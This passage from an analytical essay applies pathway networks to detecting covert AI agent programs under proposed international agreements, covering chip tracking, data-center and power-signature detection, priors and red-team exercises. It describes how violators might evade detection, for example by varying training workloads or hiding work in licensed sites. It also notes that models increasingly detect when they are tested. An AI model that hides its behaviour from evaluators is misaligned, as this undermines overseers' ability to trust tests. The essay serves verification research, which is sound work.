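Statistical models avoid some of these problems because software fits them to every country at once, and nobody picks the evidence case by case. But Montgomery and Sagan argued in 2009 that researchers often choose datasets for convenience, leave out factors such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and use poor proxies for the nonproliferation regime. They used the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan to show the danger of relying on stock datasets, and warned against hastily applying such results to policy. Most of these criticisms apply to the Pacific Northwest network, which draws on two stock datasets and represents the regime by a points system. Montgomery and Sagan also called for more research on outliers, and Libya would be a good first case.

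The historical data used to test the models are also uncertain. Jo and Gartzke date a program from the year in which a country's highest decision maker authorized it, and they acknowledge that secrecy makes such judgments controversial. The dates are reasonably reliable for the declared nuclear powers. But a program that has stayed secret is recorded as no program, so correctly detecting it would lower a model's score.

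A model that fits past data well may still predict poorly, because a flexible model can fit chance features of the cases used to build it. The standard remedy is cross-validation, in which the researcher fits the model to some of the cases and tests it on the rest. Mark Bell did this in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that most of the usual variables predicted poorly. Bell also used extreme bounds analysis, which repeats a regression with many different combinations of variables to see whether a result survives, and random forests, which average many decision trees and can find complicated patterns that a regression would miss. Bell found that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

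This is a serious problem for any model that uses the same variables, including the Pacific Northwest network. It doesn't rule these models out, because variables that predict poorly one at a time could still be useful in combination, and experts may know things that aren't in the data. Cross-validation is also very noisy with so few programs. If a researcher divides Bleek's seventeen launches into five groups, each group has only three or four, and missing one more launch lowers that group's success rate by at least 25 percentage points.

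Later researchers have made prediction their main goal. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, note that earlier quantitative studies mostly tried to explain why states sought weapons. They use statistical learning to build a predictive model and compare how well different theories predict cases that were not used to fit the model.

The causes of proliferation may also have changed. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that most studies assume the same causes in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to get and the nonproliferation regime did not exist at first. Kaplow looks for changes by fitting models to a rolling window of years. For example, a model might be fitted to 1950–1969 and tested on the early 1970s, with both periods then moved forward and the test repeated. If a variable predicts well in early windows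 but badly in later ones, probability tables based on Cold War frequencies will be misleading.

A rolling window is closer to real forecasting than the other tests, because the model uses only data from earlier years. But the researcher still knows the whole history when choosing the variables, and only a forecast published in advance removes that advantage. None of the back-casts and case studies described here includes one. Collecting enough of these forecasts would be slow, because Bleek's seventeen launches average about one every four or five years since the start of the nuclear age. A modeler who began publishing forecasts today might wait two decades for four or five new programs to test them against.

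## Drawing a pathway network for autonomous AI agents

Physics determines what each nuclear route requires, which gives the nuclear route networks an advantage even with few test cases. A network for hidden AI development would need steps that are about as fixed. An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. A covert agent program is hidden development of such agents in breach of a rule or agreement. International agreements against such development are still only proposals, so a modeler also has to guess what they would forbid.

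### The steps and their gates

In late 2026, a developer building an agent usually starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts long tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Software around the model lets it use tools such as a web browser. The developer tests the agent and then deploys it. Nearly all of this runs on specialized AI chips.

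A pathway network could represent the steps like this:

| Step | Gate | Inputs | What an outsider might observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | OR | A secret site, misuse of declared chips, rented chips, many small sites | Chip orders, cooling equipment, electricity use, rental payments |
| Base model | OR | Train it, buy it, steal it, download it | A long training run, a contract, a break-in; almost nothing for a download |
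| Reinforcement learning | AND | Base model, computing power, practice tasks with a way to score them, researchers (human or AI) | Chip use, hiring, purchases of practice tasks |
| Tools and software | OR | Write the software, buy it, adapt public code | Very little |
| Trials | AND | Trained model, tools, somewhere to test | Contact with outside computers, leaks from staff |
| Use | AND | Working agent, chips to run it, systems for it to act on | Unexplained automated activity |

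A program can skip some of these steps. A stolen or downloaded model may already have had reinforcement learning on long tasks, and early use can double as a trial. Without the trials, the gates for a working agent are

$$\text{chips} \;\text{AND}\; \text{tools} \;\text{AND}\; \big[\text{finished model} \;\text{OR}\; (\text{base model} \;\text{AND}\; \text{reinforcement learning})\big]$$

where a finished model is one that somebody else has already trained as an agent.

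The OR gate for the base model matters most. Suppose a program has a 95% chance of getting enough chips to run its agent, 95% of getting the tools, 10% of getting a finished model and 30% of succeeding at reinforcement learning. If it has a 20% chance of getting a base model, its chance of a working agent is 14%. If it can download a suitable base model, that chance rises to 33%, and preventing secret pretraining no longer makes a difference.

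This calculation treats the inputs as independent, but the same chips can serve several steps. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, points out that developers use chips built for inference (running a trained model) for reinforcement learning and for generating training data. Chips are therefore a shared component, like the process gas in uranium enrichment, so finding them reveals little about which step a program has reached.

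Almost every node also needs a second parent, "ordinary AI business", because AI companies order chips, hire researchers and train agents for their customers. In a country with an AI industry, these activities are weak evidence of a forbidden program, just as construction is weak evidence of a weapons program in a country with a civil nuclear power plan.

### Counting chips

Fissile material is useful to inspectors because every nuclear weapon needs it, they can measure it, and producing it takes large plants. Computing power is its closest counterpart in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a supply chain with very few firms at some stages. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently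 build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. A government that wanted to stop the supply would need to watch only a few places.

Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. When Epoch AI surveyed large data centers, it could match only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it did not look for small data centers.

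Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and Chinese governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the group's scenario for an agreement between the two countries. But the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million is still about 300,000 chips, enough for a very large secret site.

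Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how accurate such counts are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) The high end of that range is more than five times the low end, a wide margin for objects that can in principle be counted.

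An inspector could also look for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container |

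The largest of these sites stands out because it fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. In one test, software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW. Four sites are too few to set the detection limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. These results also apply only when nobody is trying to hide the sites. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

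Electricity records have similar limits. A 10 MW data center draws power day and night, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A smaller data center is one of many thousands of similar customers.

### How much computing the rule allows

Whether small sites matter depends on the rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted an agreement to halt dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the agreement would require the registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find only sites more than 600 times that size.

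The proposals also limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. It sets a lower limit of 10²³ for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Two other proposals reviewed by Koopmanschap and Barten put the ban on training at 10²⁷. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, which is a rough figure, a site would reach these limits after the following times:

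| Site | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 8 years |

A site too small for satellites to find could not exceed the higher limit in any useful time, so the comparison with fissile material works well there. But a container of chips could exceed MIRI's post-training limit within a month. A program could therefore hide the stage in which a model becomes an agent more easily than any other stage.

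### Where the comparison with fissile material fails

A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy to other chips, and inspectors who later seize the original chips don't recover the copies. Plutonium has to be physically moved, and each kilogram can go into only one weapon. Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, let a program skip pretraining, usually the most expensive step. Nuclear weapons programs have no comparable legal, public source of enriched uranium.

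The computing power needed for a given ability also keeps falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that it halves every six to eight months. Suppose training an agent takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, or about 100 MW. Two years from now, the same training would take 12,500 if the requirement halves every eight months, or 6,250 if it halves every six.

Chip performance per watt is also growing, by a factor of 1.6 a year according to an estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). After two years, the site would therefore need only about 5 MW in the slower case and 2.4 MW in the faster one, both below the size that satellites can reliably find. Better weapon designs can also reduce the fissile material in a bomb, but much more slowly.

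A small covert program that copies a method from a large company may save less than these averages. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important improvements to AI methods work differently in small and large training runs.

There are also signs that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organization METR, analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 base models. The figures measure how badly each model predicts code it did not see in training, so lower is better. They fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

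A base model can improve because its developer found better methods or used more chips, and only better methods help a program that has few chips. The jump therefore does not show that the computing needed for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, on more computing power. This is a guess, as gw concedes, but it fits the timing. If it is right, part of the jump is a one-time catch-up.

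Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that matters most here, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two programs could have equally good base models while only one of them had a capable agent. An outsider also could not calculate the loss of a secret model, so the loss would be an unobserved node in the network.

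Finally, no physical line separates an agent from a tool. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and compare that with what a weapon needs. But the same AI model can answer one question at a time or, with different software around it, work for hours without supervision. Tests can measure what a model can do, but Scher points out that inspectors need access to the model and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A rule would have to define the forbidden agent by its abilities or its use, and any vagueness in that definition would make the network's last node vague too.

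### Work on verifying AI agreements

Researchers have mostly approached the problem as arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found that the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations, though this record omits any violations nobody has found. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most notably the IAEA's older safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities. AI verification is also divided between declared and undeclared sites, and the methods for declared sites are much further along.

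In an early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), inspectors would sample registered chips to check for forbidden training. A developer who used fewer chips for longer would barely reduce the chance of being caught. If inspectors have a 10% chance of missing a run in one period, halving the chips raises that chance to about 32% per period, but the run now lasts two periods, and the chance of missing it in both is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10% again. In Shavit's fuller calculation, stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. However, inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

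*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have a 98% chance. The operator of a secret site has no reason to attach monitoring devices or leave the chips' security features on, so only the three layers that rely on people would remain, with a combined chance of 88%. Assuming independence is generous, because an operator who screens staff carefully weakens all three at once. The study concludes that the technical layers still need much more research.

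Some of that research has begun. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 96, far higher than that of any indicator in the nuclear examples.

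Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the training. The best one varied the amount of work in each cycle and escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute readings. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this method also took 93% to 267% more computing to get the same result.

These figures come from simulated power data rather than a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may also be harder to recognize, because the chips spend much of their time running the model, as they do when serving customers. The method also requires knowing where the site is, so that a meter can be installed.

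Most proposals share this focus on known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that they pay more attention to supervising known chips than to finding hidden ones. Two of the eight include no measures for finding hidden sites. In Scher's catalog of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, eight target covert projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews and sting operations, which are largely the methods governments already use to look for secret weapons programs.

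Inspection measures that give one state more assurance may also reveal strategically valuable information about the other, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication. Limiting what inspectors see leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand further measures.

### No published network for covert agent programs

Nobody appears to have published a pathway network for covert agent programs, with a node for each step, gates between nodes and a probability that a program exists. The available probabilities cover separate parts of the problem, such as Shavit's for sampled chips and those of Kimpson and colleagues for power readings. The AI Futures Project's 98.5% figure is for locating chips, not recognizing how someone uses them.

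The LessWrong post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* is the closest thing to an indicator network. It proposes tracking key nodes in AI infrastructure to detect large training runs or preparations for them, and it could supply the first rows of the table of steps above. Such a system would detect much less of a program that starts from a downloaded model and never carries out a large training run.

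A modeler might also adapt the detection model in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, in which the odds of detecting a secret nuclear program depend on whether technology favors hiding or finding it. The model assumes a 50% chance of detection when technology favors neither. An AI version would need a similar assumption, with even less historical evidence to support it.

### Bayesian networks for AI misuse

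Bayesian networks do exist for another AI risk, the harm that people could do with an AI system's help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents a cyberattack, such as a ransomware attack, as a sequence of tactics T₁ to Tₙ. Experts estimate the chance that each tactic succeeds if the one before it has succeeded, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

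$$P(\text{attack}) = P(T_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n} P(T_i \mid T_{i-1})$$

For example, an attack that uses three tactics with success chances of 80%, 60% and 50% succeeds 24% of the time. If an AI system raises the 60% chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 36% of the time.

The network also has indicator nodes for an AI system's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. A user enters the scores, and the network updates the chances of success and the expected yearly losses. The study compares attackers who have the best AI systems of the time with attackers whose AI gets top scores on both tests.

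The link between test scores and real attacks comes from expert judgment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a related study in which twenty specialists estimated how likely attackers would be to develop and deploy malware with help from an AI system that could solve Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. The researchers then used a Bayesian method to fit a curve to the estimates, giving less weight to points on which the experts disagreed. They intended the curve to show a general trend, not precise probabilities.

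*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for deciding when a cyber risk has become intolerable, and describes their use in AI risk management as underexplored. The nuclear models are well over a decade older, but the AI networks can draw on tests such as Cybench, which anyone with access to an AI system can repeat, unlike a country's decision to seek a bomb.

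That advantage mostly disappears for a covert program, which would not publish its scores or let outsiders test its models. The cyberattack networks also work in the easier direction, from a known ability to its likely consequences. A detection network has to infer a hidden purpose from chip orders and power bills, so it also needs an estimate of how likely the same evidence would be at an ordinary company. The sequence of tactics would be worth borrowing, but the indicators would have to be different.

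### Large sites and faint traces

The case for a usable network is strongest for large training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that big data centers are hard to replace. The largest successful training run spread over many locations had reached only about 0.1% of a frontier model's scale, and it still used advanced AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret.

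Research on new methods also eventually needs large experiments. Scher reports that many ideas that work well in small tests fail at larger scale. A covert group with a small secret site might therefore want to use a large, monitored site for its final training. Inspectors reviewing the training code there could notice an unpublished method, which would be much stronger evidence of a hidden program than the purchase of a few hundred chips.

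Other evidence in Scher's paper supports the opposite view. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Chips and data centers are also the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, so analysts would have to assess the other nodes in the network using human sources, financial records or intercepted messages. Even when analysts find a site, they may learn little about its purpose. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much.

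The two sides are partly describing different programs. A group that wants an agent better than any it could download probably needs a great deal of computing power, so the hardware nodes would work much as fissile material does in the nuclear networks. A group that only wants to adapt a published model could bypass every large node. A network would therefore need a node for how capable an agent the group wants, like BANE's node for the arsenal a state wants, and its value would determine which indicators are worth checking. MIRI tries to cover both groups with its limit of 16 H100s, but enforcing it would require inspectors who can find clusters that small.

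Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and both depend on how many people know the secret. If each person has an independent 1% chance per year of exposing the program, a program with a staff of 500 has a 99% chance of being exposed within a year, while one with a staff of 20 has an 18% chance. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to watch for unexplained departures. But AI companies are automating AI research, and once AI systems can do it on their own, a covert program would need chips but hardly any researchers.

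## Filling an AI network with probabilities and testing it

A network for covert agent programs would need a prior probability that such a program exists, a probability table for every step and indicator, and a test of whether its results are right. Nuclear modelers were short of data for all three. AI modelers have even less data for the prior, but they could measure some of the probabilities in the tables better, because there are many ordinary AI companies to compare a suspicious one with.

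### Where a prior could come from

The nuclear modelers at least had past programs to count, such as the seventeen whose launches are on Bleek's list. There is no such count for covert agent programs, because the agreements they would breach have only been proposed.

A modeler also has to decide whose program the prior refers to. Scher lists three kinds of likely violator: governments with secret data centers, established AI companies, and academics or other small groups with few resources. Each kind needs its own prior. The number of candidates also matters, because a probability that looks negligible for one country can still be worrying for the agreement as a whole. If each of 50 countries has an independent 1% chance of running a covert program, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them does.

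The modeler could ask experts, as the nuclear teams did, but this assumes that experts know something about an event that has never happened. Enough experts are also hard to find. In the malware study described earlier, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, only seven of the twenty specialists answered every question, and some interpreted the questions differently from the rest. Cyberattacks happen every day, so those specialists had far more experience with their subject than anyone has with covert agent programs.

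Researchers have also prompted language models to answer as experts would. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares such answers with human estimates for a ransomware attack. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. They also varied less than the humans' answers, which could mean real agreement or a lack of diversity. Unlike the human estimates, they did not always imply more risk as the AI system became able to solve harder tasks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats simulated experts as a possible supplement because human experts are scarce and expensive, but notes that the priors they supply are unreliable in some respects. Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy when the humans are guessing.

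### Borrowing a rate of cheating

A prior could instead come from how often governments and companies have broken other rules. Nuclear nonproliferation treaties bind all but ten states, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Every known program that inspectors missed under the older safeguards came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. But a count of known violators leaves out any that nobody has found. If d is the share of violators that eventually come to light, then

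$$\text{share still hidden} = \text{share known} \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

Suppose 2% of the members of some agreement are known to have cheated. The share still hidden depends almost entirely on d:

| Violators that come to light | Members still cheating in secret |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 10% | 18% |

These three detection rates come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the study of chip smuggling, which uses a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%. The researchers had no direct way to measure the rate for chips, so they based the median partly on evidence that about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud is detected.

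Smuggling also differs from breaking a treaty. The smugglers work for profit, the Chinese buyers never agreed to US export controls, and selling the chips inside China is legal. A smuggling rate also depends on whether it counts chips or cases. Two of the twelve alleged schemes in Epoch AI's main list account for almost 90% of the computing power, so a rate based on chips would mostly describe those two, while a rate based on cases would give a student with six chips the same weight as a large operation.

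Governments' accusations against each other are another possible source of data. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that by 1985 the United States claimed to have found nine Soviet violations of agreements as different as the ban on biological weapons, the SALT II missile treaty and the Helsinki Final Act, which also covers human rights. The Soviet Union did have a large secret biological weapons program, so at least one serious accusation was right. But rivals have reasons to accuse each other too readily, and a modeler would have to decide which of the nine alleged violations resemble a hidden AI project.

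The agreement would also change the prior. Scher guesses that banning frontier AI research would cut the total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. The figure doesn't translate directly into a probability, because a fall to 5% could mean that one group in twenty carries on as before or that every group continues with a twentieth of its staff. An inspector would find the second outcome much harder to detect.

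### Likelihood ratios and lawful agents

The rest of this section uses an illustrative prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, for an organization that analysts have reason to examine. The formula above gives this prior if about 29% of violators are discovered.

Suppose analysts notice that the organization has software agents running around the clock on rented cloud computers. If 90% of organizations with a covert program would show this sign, and 15% of those without one would, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 19 and the probability rises to 24%, which would justify a closer look.

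Now suppose that lawful agent work is common, so that 75% of organizations without a covert program show the same sign. The ratio is then 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and the probability rises only to 5.9%. Covert programs are as likely to show the sign as before, but it is now weak evidence because most other organizations show it too.

This has been happening quickly. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its users. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer running in a data center, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. Later in September, OpenAI launched agents called Dots, each with its own cloud computer, according to *OpenAI takes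 on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026). At first, only subscribers paying $100 a month could use Dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 and began offering them in Europe.

These customers use agents but do not develop them, so their activity mainly hides the trials and use at the end of a covert program. The activity of the companies that supply the agents hides the earlier steps, because running agents for millions of customers takes many chips. An OpenAI executive described Dots as "compute-heavy".

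Collecting more signs of this kind helps less than one might expect. Matching one indicator with a likelihood ratio of 6 would take about ten independent indicators with a ratio of 1.2, and these signs are not independent, because a single lawful business would produce most of them at once.

One half of the ratio is easier to estimate than the other. Researchers could measure the 15% or 75% by surveying ordinary AI companies, cloud providers and their customers. But nobody can observe a sample of covert programs, so the 90% has to come from reasoning about what such a program needs. An AI network could therefore have well-measured false-alarm rates long before anyone knew how many covert programs it would catch. These rates are harder to measure in the nuclear case, because few countries have a civil nuclear industry large enough for a useful comparison.

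### Confining agent work to licensed sites

A rule limiting where lawful work can take place could restore much of the lost information. MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments locate existing AI chips and bring them under monitoring. If all agent development had to take place at licensed sites, analysts could look for agent work anywhere else, a sign that most lawful companies would never show, however many agents they built.

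The table gives the results for invented but plausible rates, starting each time from a prior of 5%:

| Situation | Covert programs with the sign | Others with the sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful agent work is rare | 90% | 15% | 6 | 24% | 0.6% |
| Lawful agent work is common | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Licensing, and companies obey it | 90% | 3% | 30 | 61% | 0.5% |
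| Licensing, but most covert programs hide inside licensed sites | 40% | 3% | 13 | 41% | 3.2% |

The sign is any agent work in the first two rows and agent work outside a licensed site in the other two. The 3% stands for companies that forgot to register or misunderstood the rule. If the figure were 15%, the ratio would fall back to 6 and the licensing rule would not improve detection. So a confusing or unpopular rule would weaken the network even if nobody broke it on purpose.

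The last row is the more serious problem, because a sensible violator would want to work where agent work is normal. Inspectors then need evidence from inside the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking data centers for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, by adapting the IAEA practice of comparing a facility with its declared design. Such checks could find hidden hardware but not forbidden work on declared chips.

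The value of a register is clearest for large data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW. If there is also one secret data center of that size, one picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being the secret one. If a register lists 98% of the lawful ones, only ten lawful sites are unlisted, so an unlisted site has a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of being the secret one. The number of large data centers has surely grown since 2023, which makes a complete register more valuable and harder to keep.

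### Keeping the tables current

Many of the probabilities in an AI network would go out of date within months. A nuclear modeler can leave a probability table unchanged for years, because centrifuges need the same process gas now as they did in 1980.

The link between a site's electricity use and what it could train is one example. RAND also reports that the computing needed for a given ability halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continues and chips keep improving at the rate given earlier, the power needed falls by a factor of 4.5 a year, and a table entry would be wrong by a factor of two after five and a half months. For a program stuck with old chips, only better methods would reduce the power needed, so its entry would take eight months to become that inaccurate.

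Estimates of the trends themselves also change. Many forecasters follow METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. In a year, the horizon would become 4.5 times as long if it doubled every 5.5 months, and 8 times as long if it doubled every 4 months.

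The cost of running agents can change even faster. Forlini reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, handles harder everyday tasks for about one-seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots used when they launched in September. An indicator based on a group of agents' computing use would have needed two revisions that autumn, one for the cheaper models and another for the new customers.

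Revising the main tables two or three times a year therefore seems to be the minimum. The IAEA took five years, from 2019 to 2024, to develop its new procedure for path analysis, and a panel of specialists of whom a third answer every question would struggle to meet even twice a year. Simulated experts could keep up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes them partly because researchers can repeat the estimates quickly, and describes four checks on the results:

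- whether the language model can predict from descriptions how long hacking exercises took people to solve
- whether its estimates of harm rise with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do
- whether they move in the right direction when the attacker or the defender gets stronger
- whether they follow the same trends as estimates from human experts

Only the first of these compares the answers with facts. A model could do well on all the others even if its probabilities were much too high or too low. Small errors can change the result a lot, because the denominator of a likelihood ratio is often small. If the true rate of a sign among lawful companies is 3% but the estimate is 9%, the ratio drops from 30 to 10, and the probability of a program drops from 61% to 34%. Governments might also refuse to rely on tables that a rival country's AI system produced.

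It would be better to use experts, human or simulated, only for the numbers that nobody can measure, and to measure the rest on a schedule. A quarterly survey of ordinary companies would show when a sign had become more common. For instance, if its rate rose from 15% to 30%, the ratio would fall from 6 to 3 and the probability of a program from 24% to 14%. The arrows and gates could stay the same for longer.

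Some agency would have to fund and do this work. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing power, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, track sales of US chips. Those agencies would have the best data, but they would probably keep the tables secret, and other countries would then have no reason to accept an accusation based on them. An international body could publish its tables, but that would show violators which signs to avoid. A compromise would be to publish the method and the measured rates while keeping some indicators confidential.

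### Exercises

Without historical cases, the most direct test is an exercise in which one team hides a project and another looks for it. Kimpson and colleagues did a small part of this when they hid simulated training runs from their own power-monitoring software. But their study tested one sensor at a known site, and the same researchers did both the hiding and the detecting. An exercise for a whole network would need separate teams and a site that the searchers have to find.

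In each round, a referee could draw lots to decide whether the hiding team runs a forbidden project or an ordinary AI business. The searchers would get the records that real inspectors might have, such as chip sales, electricity bills, job advertisements and satellite images, and enter them in the network without knowing the result of the draw. The rounds should include projects of different sizes and some that start from a downloaded model. The ordinary businesses are needed to measure the rate of false alarms, which BANE's back-casts could not measure.

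Suppose the network raises an alarm in 16 of 20 rounds with a project and 1 of 20 without. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which increases a 5% prior probability of a project to 46%. But forty rounds leave a wide margin of error. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 25% at the 95% confidence level, in which case an alarm would increase the probability only to 14%.

Hiding real chips for several months is expensive, so most rounds would have to be paper exercises with invented case files. A few physical rounds could check whether the files are realistic. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pretend to run a covert project to see who would sell it chips or work for it. These would also serve as a test if the officials counted how many sellers reported being approached. A verification measure that nobody practices may not work when inspectors need it.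 The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand an inspection at short notice, and none has ever used it.

Exercises are a poor test of whistleblowers and other human sources, because the staff of a mock project aren't breaking any law and have nothing to expose. They also don't face prison if they fail. A network that did badly in an exercise might therefore do better against a real program with hundreds of uneasy employees, or worse against a government that had spent years preparing.

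### Disclosed projects and recorded forecasts

Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases could provide past examples for testing the part of the network that deals with chips. The cases range from a handful of chips to the 80,000 or so that employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted. Researchers could give the network only the records that existed before each case became public, along with records of similar buyers who did nothing wrong.

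The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows what such a record might contain. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. A gap of about 50,000 is a much better indicator than a large order, because a lawful business would seldom produce one. But another order on the list, worth $120 million, was so big that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation, and Epoch AI still counts it as a diversion. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, so the recorded answer for some cases may be wrong. The list also contains only schemes that somebody noticed, and a network that finds them could still miss better-hidden ones.

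Launches by AI companies could also serve as test cases, because companies usually keep a new model or agent secret until they announce it. For each launch, researchers could check whether the network would have identified the project six months earlier from public evidence, and whether it would have wrongly identified one at companies that launched nothing. This would give dozens of cases a year, compared with one nuclear weapons program every four or five years. But these companies kept quiet without disguising their chip purchases or building in remote places, so the results would set an upper limit on how well the network could detect a project by a government that did those things.

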